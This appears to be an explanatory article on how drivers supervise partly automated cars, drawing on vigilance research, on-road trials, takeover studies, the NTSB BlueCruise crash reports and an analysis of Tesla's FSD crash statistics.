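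Some of the misses happen because searchers respond too fast. They often correct their last answer when given the chance, so they had seen the target. A driver who reacts a moment late may not have time to correct the mistake.

Until recently, most explanations for why people miss rare targets were that they become too ready to answer "nothing there" or stop before they have looked everywhere. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mind wandering was another cause. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else.

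People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. When Dewis and colleagues left mind wandering out of their statistical models of the misses, the models became much worse, but leaving out rarity made them no worse. But the evidence relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, and someone who had just answered carelessly may have been more willing to admit daydreaming, although the experimenters gave no feedback on errors. Targets in 10% of displays are also more common than dangerous failures in a car.

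If the finding holds for driving, it is a problem for supervision, because a person can daydream while looking straight at the road. It also fits vigilance research, where lapses of attention have become a leading explanation for why people get worse at monitoring over time.

### More automation, worse recovery

Designers can have a system only highlight hazards, recommend an action, or carry it out. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As automation increased, performance in normal operation improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well.

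The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to helping them choose what to do. Supervised self-driving is well past that point, since the car chooses the manoeuvre and carries it out. This evidence suggests that a system that warns about a pedestrian and one that steers around the pedestrian pose different problems for the driver, even if they use the same cameras.

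The pattern is less certain for experienced professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. The disagreement matters less for private drivers, who have neither the training nor the colleagues of a control-room crew, but it suggests that good training and teamwork might prevent some of the harm.

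More automation may still make people safer overall even if they respond worse when it fails, for example if it prevents 100 ordinary mistakes for every failure they handle badly. The 2014 analysis establishes the direction of both effects, but whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often each situation arises.

### Is complacency an explanation?

In 2004 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday label that appears to explain an accident without doing so. An investigator concludes that an operator missed a failure because of complacency, and the evidence for the complacency is the missed failure itself. This explanation is circular, can fit almost any accident after the fact, and shifts attention from the machine's design to the operator's character.

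Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008, arguing that researchers can measure the disputed concepts independently of the performance those concepts are meant to explain. They focused on trust, workload and situation awareness, citing behavioural and physiological measures as well as questionnaires. Their argument is persuasive for laboratory research, where an experimenter can vary a machine's reliability and count how often people check it, but it doesn't justify an accident report that infers complacency from the accident itself.

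Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, argued that someone who checks a reliable machine less often may be acting sensibly. Even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and find that they checked less often than that.

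A simple model illustrates the point. Suppose each check costs an operator c in effort, failures occur λ times an hour, and an unnoticed failure does D worth of damage per hour until the next check. With a check every τ hours, a failure lasts τ/2 on average before the operator finds it:

cost per hour = c/τ + λDτ/2

The cost is lowest when the interval between checks is τ = √(2c/(λD)). If the machine becomes 100 times more reliable, this interval becomes ten times longer, so an operator who starts checking a tenth as often has done nothing wrong.

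Driving changes the calculation, because a failure may leave only a couple of seconds to act. Suppose the driver has to look within a time w of the failure to prevent a crash that costs L. A driver who glances at the road at intervals τ longer than w catches a share w/τ of failures:

cost per hour = c/τ + λL(1 − w/τ) = λL + (c − λLw)/τ

The interval now appears only in the last term. If λLw is greater than c, every extra glance is worth the effort, so the driver should look often enough to catch every failure. If λLw is smaller than c, the driver does best not to look at all. People tend to drift into glancing occasionally, which is never the best choice in this model.

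If the software fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours and each crash costs $100,000, constant watching saves $100 an hour, and most people would think that worth the effort. If an update makes failures 100 times rarer, watching saves only $1 an hour. Many people would then rather look at their phones, which might be a reasonable choice by their own reckoning.

Moray's argument is sound for an operator who knows how often the machine fails, but the owner of a supervised car doesn't know that. By the rule of three, 24,000 miles without a dangerous failure can't rule out one every 8,000 miles, so an owner who relaxes because of that record is guessing at λ. The driver also underestimates the loss L, because part of it falls on cyclists, pedestrians and people in other cars, who had no say in how closely the driver watched.

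## How drivers behave and react in partly automated cars

People driving on real roads have more at stake than volunteers in a laboratory, so researchers have also studied drivers on the road. They have put cameras in cars, lent the cars to people for weeks at a time, and counted how often the drivers did something other than drive.

### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, ran the best-known of these trials with MIT's AgeLab. Each volunteer drove a 2017 Volvo S90 around Boston for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 highway system that keeps the car in its lane at a set speed and following distance. The driver must keep their hands on the wheel. Volunteers chose how much to use the system.

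When the first ten drivers got the car, they were about as attentive with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month of use, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement with the system on, such as handling a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures come from a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), issued after the institute found errors in how it had coded the video. The 17-fold increase was from a very low starting rate. A later analysis of the same drivers found that hands-off time with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% in the first two weeks to 6.2% in the last two.

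Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) did that analysis in *Rinse and repeat*, adding two more groups for a total of 29 drivers and 139 hours on highways. For each second of video, analysts noted whether the driver was busy with a phone, the car's screen or controls, food, grooming, or some other object.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist |
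|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, but by the end they were distracted more often. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. In the first two weeks, its distractions with Pilot Assist lasted 19 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 62 mph to travel about a third of a mile.

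The groups also differed in what distracted them. In Group A, using Pilot Assist was associated with more typing and tapping on phones, which rose from 1.3% to 6.3% of the time. Group B rarely used electronics by the end but spent 24% of its time eating, grooming and doing similar things. Group C was mostly distracted by handling phones and the car's controls.

Several things could explain why group C behaved so differently. Its members drove a lot on highways, their training stressed the system's benefits while the earlier groups' training had stressed its limits, and Volvo had updated the software twice by then. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), the journal version of the study, suggests that long experience with roads where the system works well may lead to distraction sooner. If so, heavy users of FSD (Supervised) probably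 resemble group C more than the cautious beginners in group A.

Some figures in the table come from very little driving. Group B's 24.7% is a share of 0.6 hours, or about nine minutes of distraction among ten people, and a couple of long meals could account for most of it. The difference between Pilot Assist and hand driving was statistically clear for group B in the second half and for group C in the first, but not for group A in either half. IIHS's public summary makes a stronger claim, reporting more distraction in all three groups.

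The coding also counts only tasks, so it classes a driver who eats while watching the road as distracted but misses one who looks ahead while thinking about something else. Distraction may also do less harm when the car is steering. Reagan and colleagues expect that, all else being equal, a driver who reaches for a drink is safer with lane centring than without it, but nobody has shown how far this offsets the extra time drivers spend on other things.

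### Tesla drivers learn the reminders

In a second trial by IIHS and MIT, fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for a short time, it displayed a reminder, then gave louder warnings, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

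Volunteers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). About half the time, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. Owners quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also complain of being warned while holding the wheel. Drivers probably learn to treat the warnings as a nuisance when about half of them are wrong.

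Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. Fewer reminders escalated because the drivers had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel. The video suggests that they had become less attentive, because in the seconds around each reminder they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. The count of escalations alone is therefore a misleading measure of attention.

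One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times that the warnings escalated to a lockout. In a sample of 14 people, a single careless driver can dominate a result. On the road, too, a small share of owners could account for a large share of the missed failures.

These trials also tested older systems on highways. FSD (Supervised) drives in cities too and monitors the driver with a cabin camera, which should catch some of the behaviour that a steering sensor misses. FSD also makes fewer mistakes, which gives drivers less reason to watch the road. The Volvo and Autopilot trials can't show which effect is larger.

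### Larger samples and a contrary result

Data from people driving their own cars are consistent with the IIHS trials. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) combined four sets of recordings from everyday driving. Drivers turned to other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when their car's Level 2 system was on than when it was off. An earlier analysis by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) found that drivers with experience of these systems were almost twice as likely to do something distracting while the system was active.

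Comparisons like these can mislead, because the driver decides when to switch the system on. A driver may switch it on to answer a message that they would otherwise have answered while steering. In that case, the automation would not have caused the distraction. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of the American motoring association, is studying this with VTTI. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a study of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, that will examine whether people turn the system on when they plan to do something else or are getting sleepy. The foundation published the plan in June 2025 without findings.

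An earlier AAA project, from 2023, studied 30 participants who were new to vehicle automation, according to AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*. They took part in a test session, drove for some weeks, and then repeated the session. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues report in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* that the road study lasted six to eight weeks. During the test sessions, participants also did a detection task, responding to a simple signal while driving. Slow responses mean that the driving leaves little spare mental capacity.

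By this measure, people worked harder with the automation on than off, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety concluded that they may have been paying more attention to the road. That is plausible for newcomers, who have to watch both the traffic and an unfamiliar machine, and it fits the low distraction of groups A and B in their first two weeks. But the task measures only how busy the mind is, so it can't show what drivers were thinking about. A test session also differs from a commute, and AutoVision News reports that the participants' overall attention to driving fell as the study went on.

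Regular users probably do things other than driving more often when the system is on. The size of the increase is much less clear, because estimates range from no reliable difference to several times as often.

### The stages of a takeover

A distracted driver can still prevent a crash by taking control in time. Suppose the car is heading for a stalled lorry. The driver has to notice the lorry, understand that it is stationary and that the car isn't going to stop, decide whether to brake or steer, and then act, which includes putting down whatever they were holding and moving a foot to the pedal.

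Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 129 studies that measured how long drivers take to resume control, from the event or warning to their first braking, steering or button press. Average times in the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. For Level 2 systems, the average was 2.14 seconds.

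Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, and those comparisons give an idea of what slows people down.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Having had the eyes closed | 1.19 s longer |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| Getting a request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
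| Hearing the request, compared with only seeing it | 1.41 s shorter |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |

Drivers holding a phone take much longer to take back control than drivers looking at a fixed screen, partly because they have to move their hands back to the wheel. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, this movement took longer than perceiving the signal and thinking about it.

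The last row matters for anyone who supervises a reliable car. Most of the experiments put each participant through several takeovers, so the average takeover times are shorter than they would be for a first attempt, which is what an owner faces when the car fails dangerously for the first time in five years.

The averages have other weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues warn that they give little information about the unusually slow responses that cause crashes. The published averages also leave out participants who never reacted. Only five of the studies used a real car, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, notes that response times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

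Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. They averaged 3.95 seconds in situations with low urgency and 2.25 seconds in urgent ones, because a driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and settles in the seat first. The short average for Level 2 systems therefore doesn't prove that their drivers were more alert.

### Why a silent failure is harder

An audible takeover request interrupts whatever the driver is doing and has a plain meaning, so the driver has little left to notice or work out. In a silent failure, nothing changes in the cabin. For example, a car that has failed to detect a red light approaches it as smoothly as if the light were green.

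The driver has to notice the hazard unaided and then predict what the car will do about it. In ordinary driving, a person who sees a queue ahead brakes without needing to make that prediction. A supervising driver has usually watched the car brake for hundreds of queues and reasonably expects it to brake for this one. The only sign of failure is that the car has not slowed down when it should have, and by then the driver has less time left to brake.

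The 0.58 seconds in the table probably understates the difference, because it comes from experiments in which the people without a warning did respond, usually to an event the experimenters had made hard to miss.

At 70 mph, a car covers 103 feet a second. During a three-second response, which is realistic for someone holding a phone, it travels 308 feet, slightly more than the length of an American football field without its end zones. It then needs another 230 feet or so to stop with hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²). If a stationary vehicle comes into view 400 feet ahead, the outcome depends almost entirely on the response:

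| Response time | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 297 feet | Stops with 68 feet to spare |
| 2 seconds | 195 feet | Hits the vehicle at 27 mph |
| 3 seconds | 92 feet | Hits the vehicle at 54 mph |

The second and third seconds each raise the impact speed by about 27 mph, but the energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed, so a crash after three seconds has four times the energy of a crash after two. When it is too late to avoid the crash by braking, a driver may still avoid it by steering into a free lane, but only if they know the lane is free.

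### Eyes on the obstacle, hands on the wheel

A Volvo Cars experiment tested how drivers react when they are watching the road and the car, without warning, fails to respond to an obstacle. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a car on a test track for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle without trouble. The vehicle in front then changed lanes abruptly, revealing either a stationary inflatable car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking straight at it.

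The researchers told the participants about the system's limits, including objects in the lane, and asked them to intervene whenever necessary. Reminders appeared when participants looked away for too long, and these did keep their eyes on the road.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up and reports another review of the video of the same 76 drivers. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation at speeds up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The obstacle was visible for a few seconds as the car came over a crest, then disappeared behind the vehicle in front and reappeared about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The car neither braked nor gave a warning.

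The drivers who crashed reacted later than the others at every step, from the first look of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Thirty of the participants had to keep their hands on the wheel throughout and were reminded if they let go. This requirement changed neither how they responded nor how often they crashed.

Expectation mattered much more. In a follow-up that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. Every driver who crashed also reported high trust in the automation. The trust ratings need some caution because participants gave them after the event, when those who had hit the inflatable car had a motive to say they thought their own car would stop.

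Another analysis of the same drives found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had given little visual attention to the road ahead in the half hour before. Monitoring drivers' eyes can therefore identify many of those at risk, but it cannot establish that a driver has understood what the car is about to do.

With 76 participants, the true share of such drivers who would crash could be anywhere from 19% to 39%. The test was also hard, because drivers had three seconds' notice and may not have expected real danger on a closed track. Still, the result is a useful correction to the assumption that drivers catch nearly every failure. If a car failed in this way once in 50,000 miles, it would crash about once in 180,000 miles if its drivers missed 28% of the failures, and once in 5 million miles if they missed 1%.

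### Takeovers on public roads

Results from real traffic are milder, partly because the records include only takeovers that happened. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers and 99 car models. The cars carried openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners install themselves. Openpilot drove the car in about a third of the recordings and only logged the factory system's actions in the rest.

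Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for planned actions such as turns and stops at red lights. That left 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured the danger by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

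This sounds as though drivers made matters worse, but much of it is arithmetic. For a gap s and a closing speed c, with the vehicle ahead holding its speed:

braking needed to avoid a collision = c²/(2s)

braking needed before time to collision starts to rise = c²/s

A driver closing at 20 mph with a gap of 20 metres avoids a collision by braking at 2 m/s², but the time to collision keeps falling unless they brake at more than 4 m/s². A calm and adequate response can therefore look like a worsening conflict. The figures do show that danger continues after the driver takes over, because half of the conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve and a quarter took more than five.

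More worryingly, a manual review of 749 of the most serious cases found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was plainly visible in the video, but the car's recorded data omitted it, showed it late, or did not match the video. Wang and Zhou can't tell whether the sensors, the software or the recording was at fault. If the cars had lost track of the vehicle ahead, these were silent failures that the drivers caught.

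People who install openpilot are enthusiasts and may know their systems' weaknesses better than most owners. The data also can't show what share of failures drivers miss, because a driver who never responds leaves no takeover to record.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Crash investigations cover the failures that drivers missed. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), on two crashes eight days apart. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at night. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

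At 9.48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Chevrolet ahead of a Ford swerved into the next lane just in time, leaving the Ford's driver in much the same situation as the drivers on Volvo's test track. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone and killed the Honda's driver. Data from the Ford show that its driver repeatedly glanced away from the road and very rarely towards it, and the NTSB concluded that the navigation screen had probably distracted the driver. Alcohol had impaired the Honda's driver, which may be why the car had stopped.

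At 3.16 a.m. on 3 March, a Hyundai Elantra and a Toyota Prius were stationary in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph. A car ahead of the Ford again swerved around them. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both stationary cars. This time alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver. Cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and she had probably been using her phone.

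The cars failed to brake largely because of how the system was designed. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and unnecessary sudden braking is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking covers stationary vehicles, but it acts only when the camera and radar together detect one with high confidence. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect systems of that generation to reach such confidence at high speed in the dark.

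These are functional insufficiencies. An attentive driver could have compensated, but only if they knew that the car might not stop. The owner's manual contains general warnings about the driver's responsibility and about unlit vehicles at night, but it does not mention that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

The system that was supposed to keep drivers attentive also had gaps. It warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds straight, but a brief glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could look at the navigation screen for four seconds, glance up, and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. The camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight.

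In both cases, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and attributed it partly to over-reliance on the automation. It listed the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were the speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and a design that let the driver use hands-free mode at that speed in a work zone. At 45 mph, the collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn earlier or reduce the impact.

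The San Antonio crash gives fairly good support to the idea that good automation makes people stop watching. The glance data are evidence of inattention that doesn't depend on the crash, so Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity doesn't apply here. But people also stare at navigation screens in cars they are steering by hand, and nobody can say whether this driver would have looked up sooner without BlueCruise.

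The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence, because a drunk driver with a phone at three in the morning might have hit the same cars without any automation. It is more relevant to a different weakness, that supervision assumes the driver is fit to supervise. The NTSB notes that the Ford's monitoring could detect distraction but was not built to detect drowsiness or impairment.

### People whose job was to watch

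Paying someone to supervise a car does not reliably keep them attentive. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a street in the Phoenix area. Uber's backup driver was there to intervene in such cases, but she was watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

Around 2013, Google let employees use self-driving cars on highways on condition that they kept paying attention. Cameras in the cars recorded some of them using phones, putting on make-up and sleeping. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, told reporters in 2017 that the company had dropped supervised driving as a product and turned to cars that never need a driver to take over. Waymo has a commercial interest in this account because it sells driverless rides, but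 Google made the decision years before it offered any.

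## How to read the crash statistics

Crash statistics count the collisions that still happen after drivers have caught some of the car's mistakes and missed others. Early in 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's comparison figures. "Active safety" here means automatic emergency braking and similar aids.

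| Driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| Hand-driven Teslas with active safety | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
| Hand-driven Teslas without active safety | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| All American drivers | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

The same 830 collisions can support a claim of 2.4, six or eight times fewer collisions, depending on the comparison. An owner needs the 2.4 figure, which compares Teslas that have similar safety features. Tesla's best-known claims use the eightfold figure.

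### Chance and bias

The 95% uncertainty in a count of 830 random events is about 1.96/√830, or 7% either way, so the true figure is probably between 5.0 and 5.7 million miles per collision. The comparison with hand-driven Teslas is about as precise, at 2.3 to 2.6 times fewer collisions per mile.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it could be due to bias. If people use the system mainly where crashes are rare, the gap will be just as wide after 44 billion miles as after 4.4 billion.

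Tesla updates its figures every quarter, and each update covers the previous twelve months, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) reports that by late July 2026, the distance per major collision had risen to 5.5 million miles, compared with 2.2 million miles for hand-driven Teslas with active safety. For minor collisions, the figures were 1.6 million miles and 717,000 miles.

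City driving grew as a share of miles over the same period. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates that non-highway roads made up 36% of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. At the collision rates Tesla measured on each kind of road in 2025, that shift alone would shorten the distance between major collisions by about 6%. The improvement on each kind of road may therefore be slightly larger than the rise from 5.3 to 5.5 million miles suggests, but that 4% rise is also within the sampling error.

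Motorhead argues that the record has worsened and that even Tesla's own reports show it. Yet Tesla's advertised advantage over American drivers grew from seven times in November 2025 to nine times a year later. Both could be true if the decline is recent, since a twelve-month average responds slowly to a few bad months.

### What counts as a collision

Tesla calls a collision major if an airbag or other single-use restraint deploys. It calls a collision minor if no such restraint deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. The car records both automatically, and Tesla counts them regardless of who was to blame. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a November 2025 critique, Koopman considers counting crashes regardless of blame good practice. He notes that General Motors, by contrast, claims zero at-fault crashes for its Super Cruise system, a figure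 that leaves out any crash the company blames on someone else.

Some of the worst crashes can fall outside both of Tesla's categories, major and minor. If a two-tonne car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 30 mph, the impact slows the car by only about 1 mph. Unless a restraint deploys, the crash may not count in either category, even if the pedestrian dies. Koopman also criticises Tesla for giving no separate figure for deaths, although it has to report fatal crashes to NHTSA.

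The comparison with all American drivers has a larger problem because the two crash counts use different definitions. Tesla's own count covers crashes that set off an airbag, but Tesla says it took the national count from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, so including them makes the average driver look worse by comparison.

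Tesla claimed that cars using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Reuters (2026) asked Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, to repeat the comparison using airbag crashes for both groups. His figure was about three times as far, and he did not consider even that a fair measure of FSD's safety because the groups differed in other ways. The federal data already included airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made this comparison itself.

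A similar correction would reduce the eightfold gap in the table to about two and a half times. It would also put the average American driver at very roughly one airbag crash per 2 million miles, about the same rate as a manually driven Tesla with active safety.

Unreported crashes bias the comparison in the other direction, against Tesla. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimate that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are never reported to the police. Tesla uses sensors to detect crashes in its own cars, so it may count some that the American average would miss. Serious crashes are more likely to be reported, so this bias probably offsets only a small part of the mismatch.

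Tesla has no direct US figures for minor collisions, or for collisions on highways and other roads separately. It estimated them by applying the proportions from its own manually driven cars to the national total. A claim such as "five times fewer off-highway collisions than the US average" therefore compares FSD with an estimate based partly on Tesla's data.

### Collisions by road type

Tesla's *Article 39* dossier, also called its evidence dashboard, makes a much better comparison. Its main data cover North America from January to October 2025 and compare Teslas using FSD (Supervised) on the newer computer to manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

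| Road | Major collisions with FSD | Per million miles with FSD | Per million miles by hand | Fewer major collisions (95% range) | Fewer minor collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% (34–54%) | 52% |
| Other main roads | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% (55–78%) | 59% |
| Busy town streets | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% (41–57%) | 52% |
| Local streets | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% (21–55%) | 48% |

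Separating highways from other roads matters because 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the hand-driven miles. On all roads combined, FSD had one major collision per 5.0 million miles and hand-driven cars had one per 2.0 million, a ratio of 2.5. But hand-driven cars covering the same number of miles on the same mix of roads as FSD would have had about 752 major collisions, compared with FSD's 382. That lowers the ratio to 2.0, so about a third of FSD's apparent extra distance between collisions came from the mix of roads.

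A twofold difference is still large, and it is the fairest summary of Tesla's American figures, although there is plenty of variation within each of the four road types. Koopman criticized Tesla's earlier report for defining "highway" vaguely when fatality rates on different American highways could differ fivefold. The dashboard limits the term to controlled-access motorways, which addresses most of his complaint.

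Between 2024 and 2025, major collisions per mile with FSD fell by 40% to 43% on each of the three road types other than highways, though the fall was statistically clear only on busy town streets. On highways the rate rose by 17%, but this could easily be chance because there were only 29 highway collisions in 2024.

### Collisions that Tesla may miss

Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD mishandles a junction, the driver takes over, and the car crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. A 30-second window would include it, but would also include crashes unrelated to the system.

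Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that sends the data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. These gaps distort comparisons with national statistics, but they distort comparisons among Teslas much less, because manually driven Teslas lose data in the same way.

By the dashboard's figures, hand-driven cars would have had about 370 more major collisions than FSD over the same mix of roads. That difference would disappear if Tesla had missed almost one FSD collision for every one it counted, and none in hand-driven cars. The five-second rule probably doesn't exclude that many, but even a modest number of omissions could matter if a disproportionate share were fatal.

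Koopman also objected that nobody outside Tesla could check its data. RDW later spent several months auditing the dashboard's collision data with the company, checking which crashes belonged to FSD, removing duplicates and comparing the results with the cars' records. The audit makes simple counting errors less likely. Tesla still doesn't publish the underlying data, so independent researchers can't try different definitions or adjustments.

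### Cars, drivers and conditions

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to figures Reuters obtained from S&P Global Mobility. Newer cars of almost every make have better crash-avoidance features. Comparing FSD with hand-driven Teslas removes most but not all of this advantage, because the FSD group contains only cars with the newer computer and the hand-driven group also includes older cars.

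People who pay for FSD may also be older, richer or more careful than other owners, and may live where the roads are better. Location alone can make as much difference as FSD appears to. On every road type, hand-driven Teslas with active safety have 38% to 45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America. On highways, American Teslas using FSD have the same rate as hand-driven Teslas in Europe.

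The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the conditions on each trip. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures do not control for traffic, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting, or difficult situations such as roadworks and unprotected turns. It describes the results as "observational associations", not causal estimates. Traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that drivers often avoid using assistance where it feels unsafe, and Koopman cites reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare.

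Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the miles on some type of road are hard and have ten times the crash rate of the easy miles. If the easy rate is 1, a person who drives all the miles by hand has an average rate of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. If FSD drives only the easy miles and is exactly as safe as a person there, its rate is 1. FSD would then appear almost twice as safe as the person, even though it prevented no crashes.

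Many drivers use the system for nearly all their driving, not just in easy conditions. Not using it in hard conditions probably explains some of the twofold difference, but no published figure shows how much.

Koopman concluded in 2025 that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than driving by hand. He also pointed to a similar analysis by Noah Goodall, who also studies automated-vehicle crashes. The dashboard has since weakened several of Koopman's objections, particularly those about old cars and road types. The evidence now leans towards a real reduction in airbag crashes when an ordinary owner drives with FSD, but the size of the reduction is uncertain, and the figures do not cover deaths separately.

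### Lane changes and tired drivers

The dashboard's study of lane changes has the best comparison group. Both groups are cars that have the newer computer and whose owners have enabled FSD, so the cars and owners are much more alike than in the main figures.

From early October to late November 2025, there were 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, so the rate with FSD was 99% lower. On other roads, it was 95% lower. FSD had no major collisions during lane changes on either type of road.

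These reductions overstate FSD's general effect, since it had only 52% fewer minor collisions on highways as a whole. Lane changes are a small part of the problem, as FSD cars had 75 minor highway collisions in October 2025 alone. The lane changes may also differ, because a person may squeeze into a gap to catch an exit, while FSD selects the timing of its own lane changes. Still, the result is good evidence that FSD changes lanes more safely than its owners do.

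Tesla also uses lane changes to argue that drivers stay attentive. Of 513 million lane changes made with FSD over two months, 2.5% followed within seven seconds of any attention warning, and 0.6% followed a request to look at the road. That 0.6% is still about 3 million lane changes. The figures also leave out inattention that the monitoring doesn't detect. In the IIHS trial with Autopilot, fewer warnings escalated as drivers learned to respond to them, even though the drivers were looking away more often.

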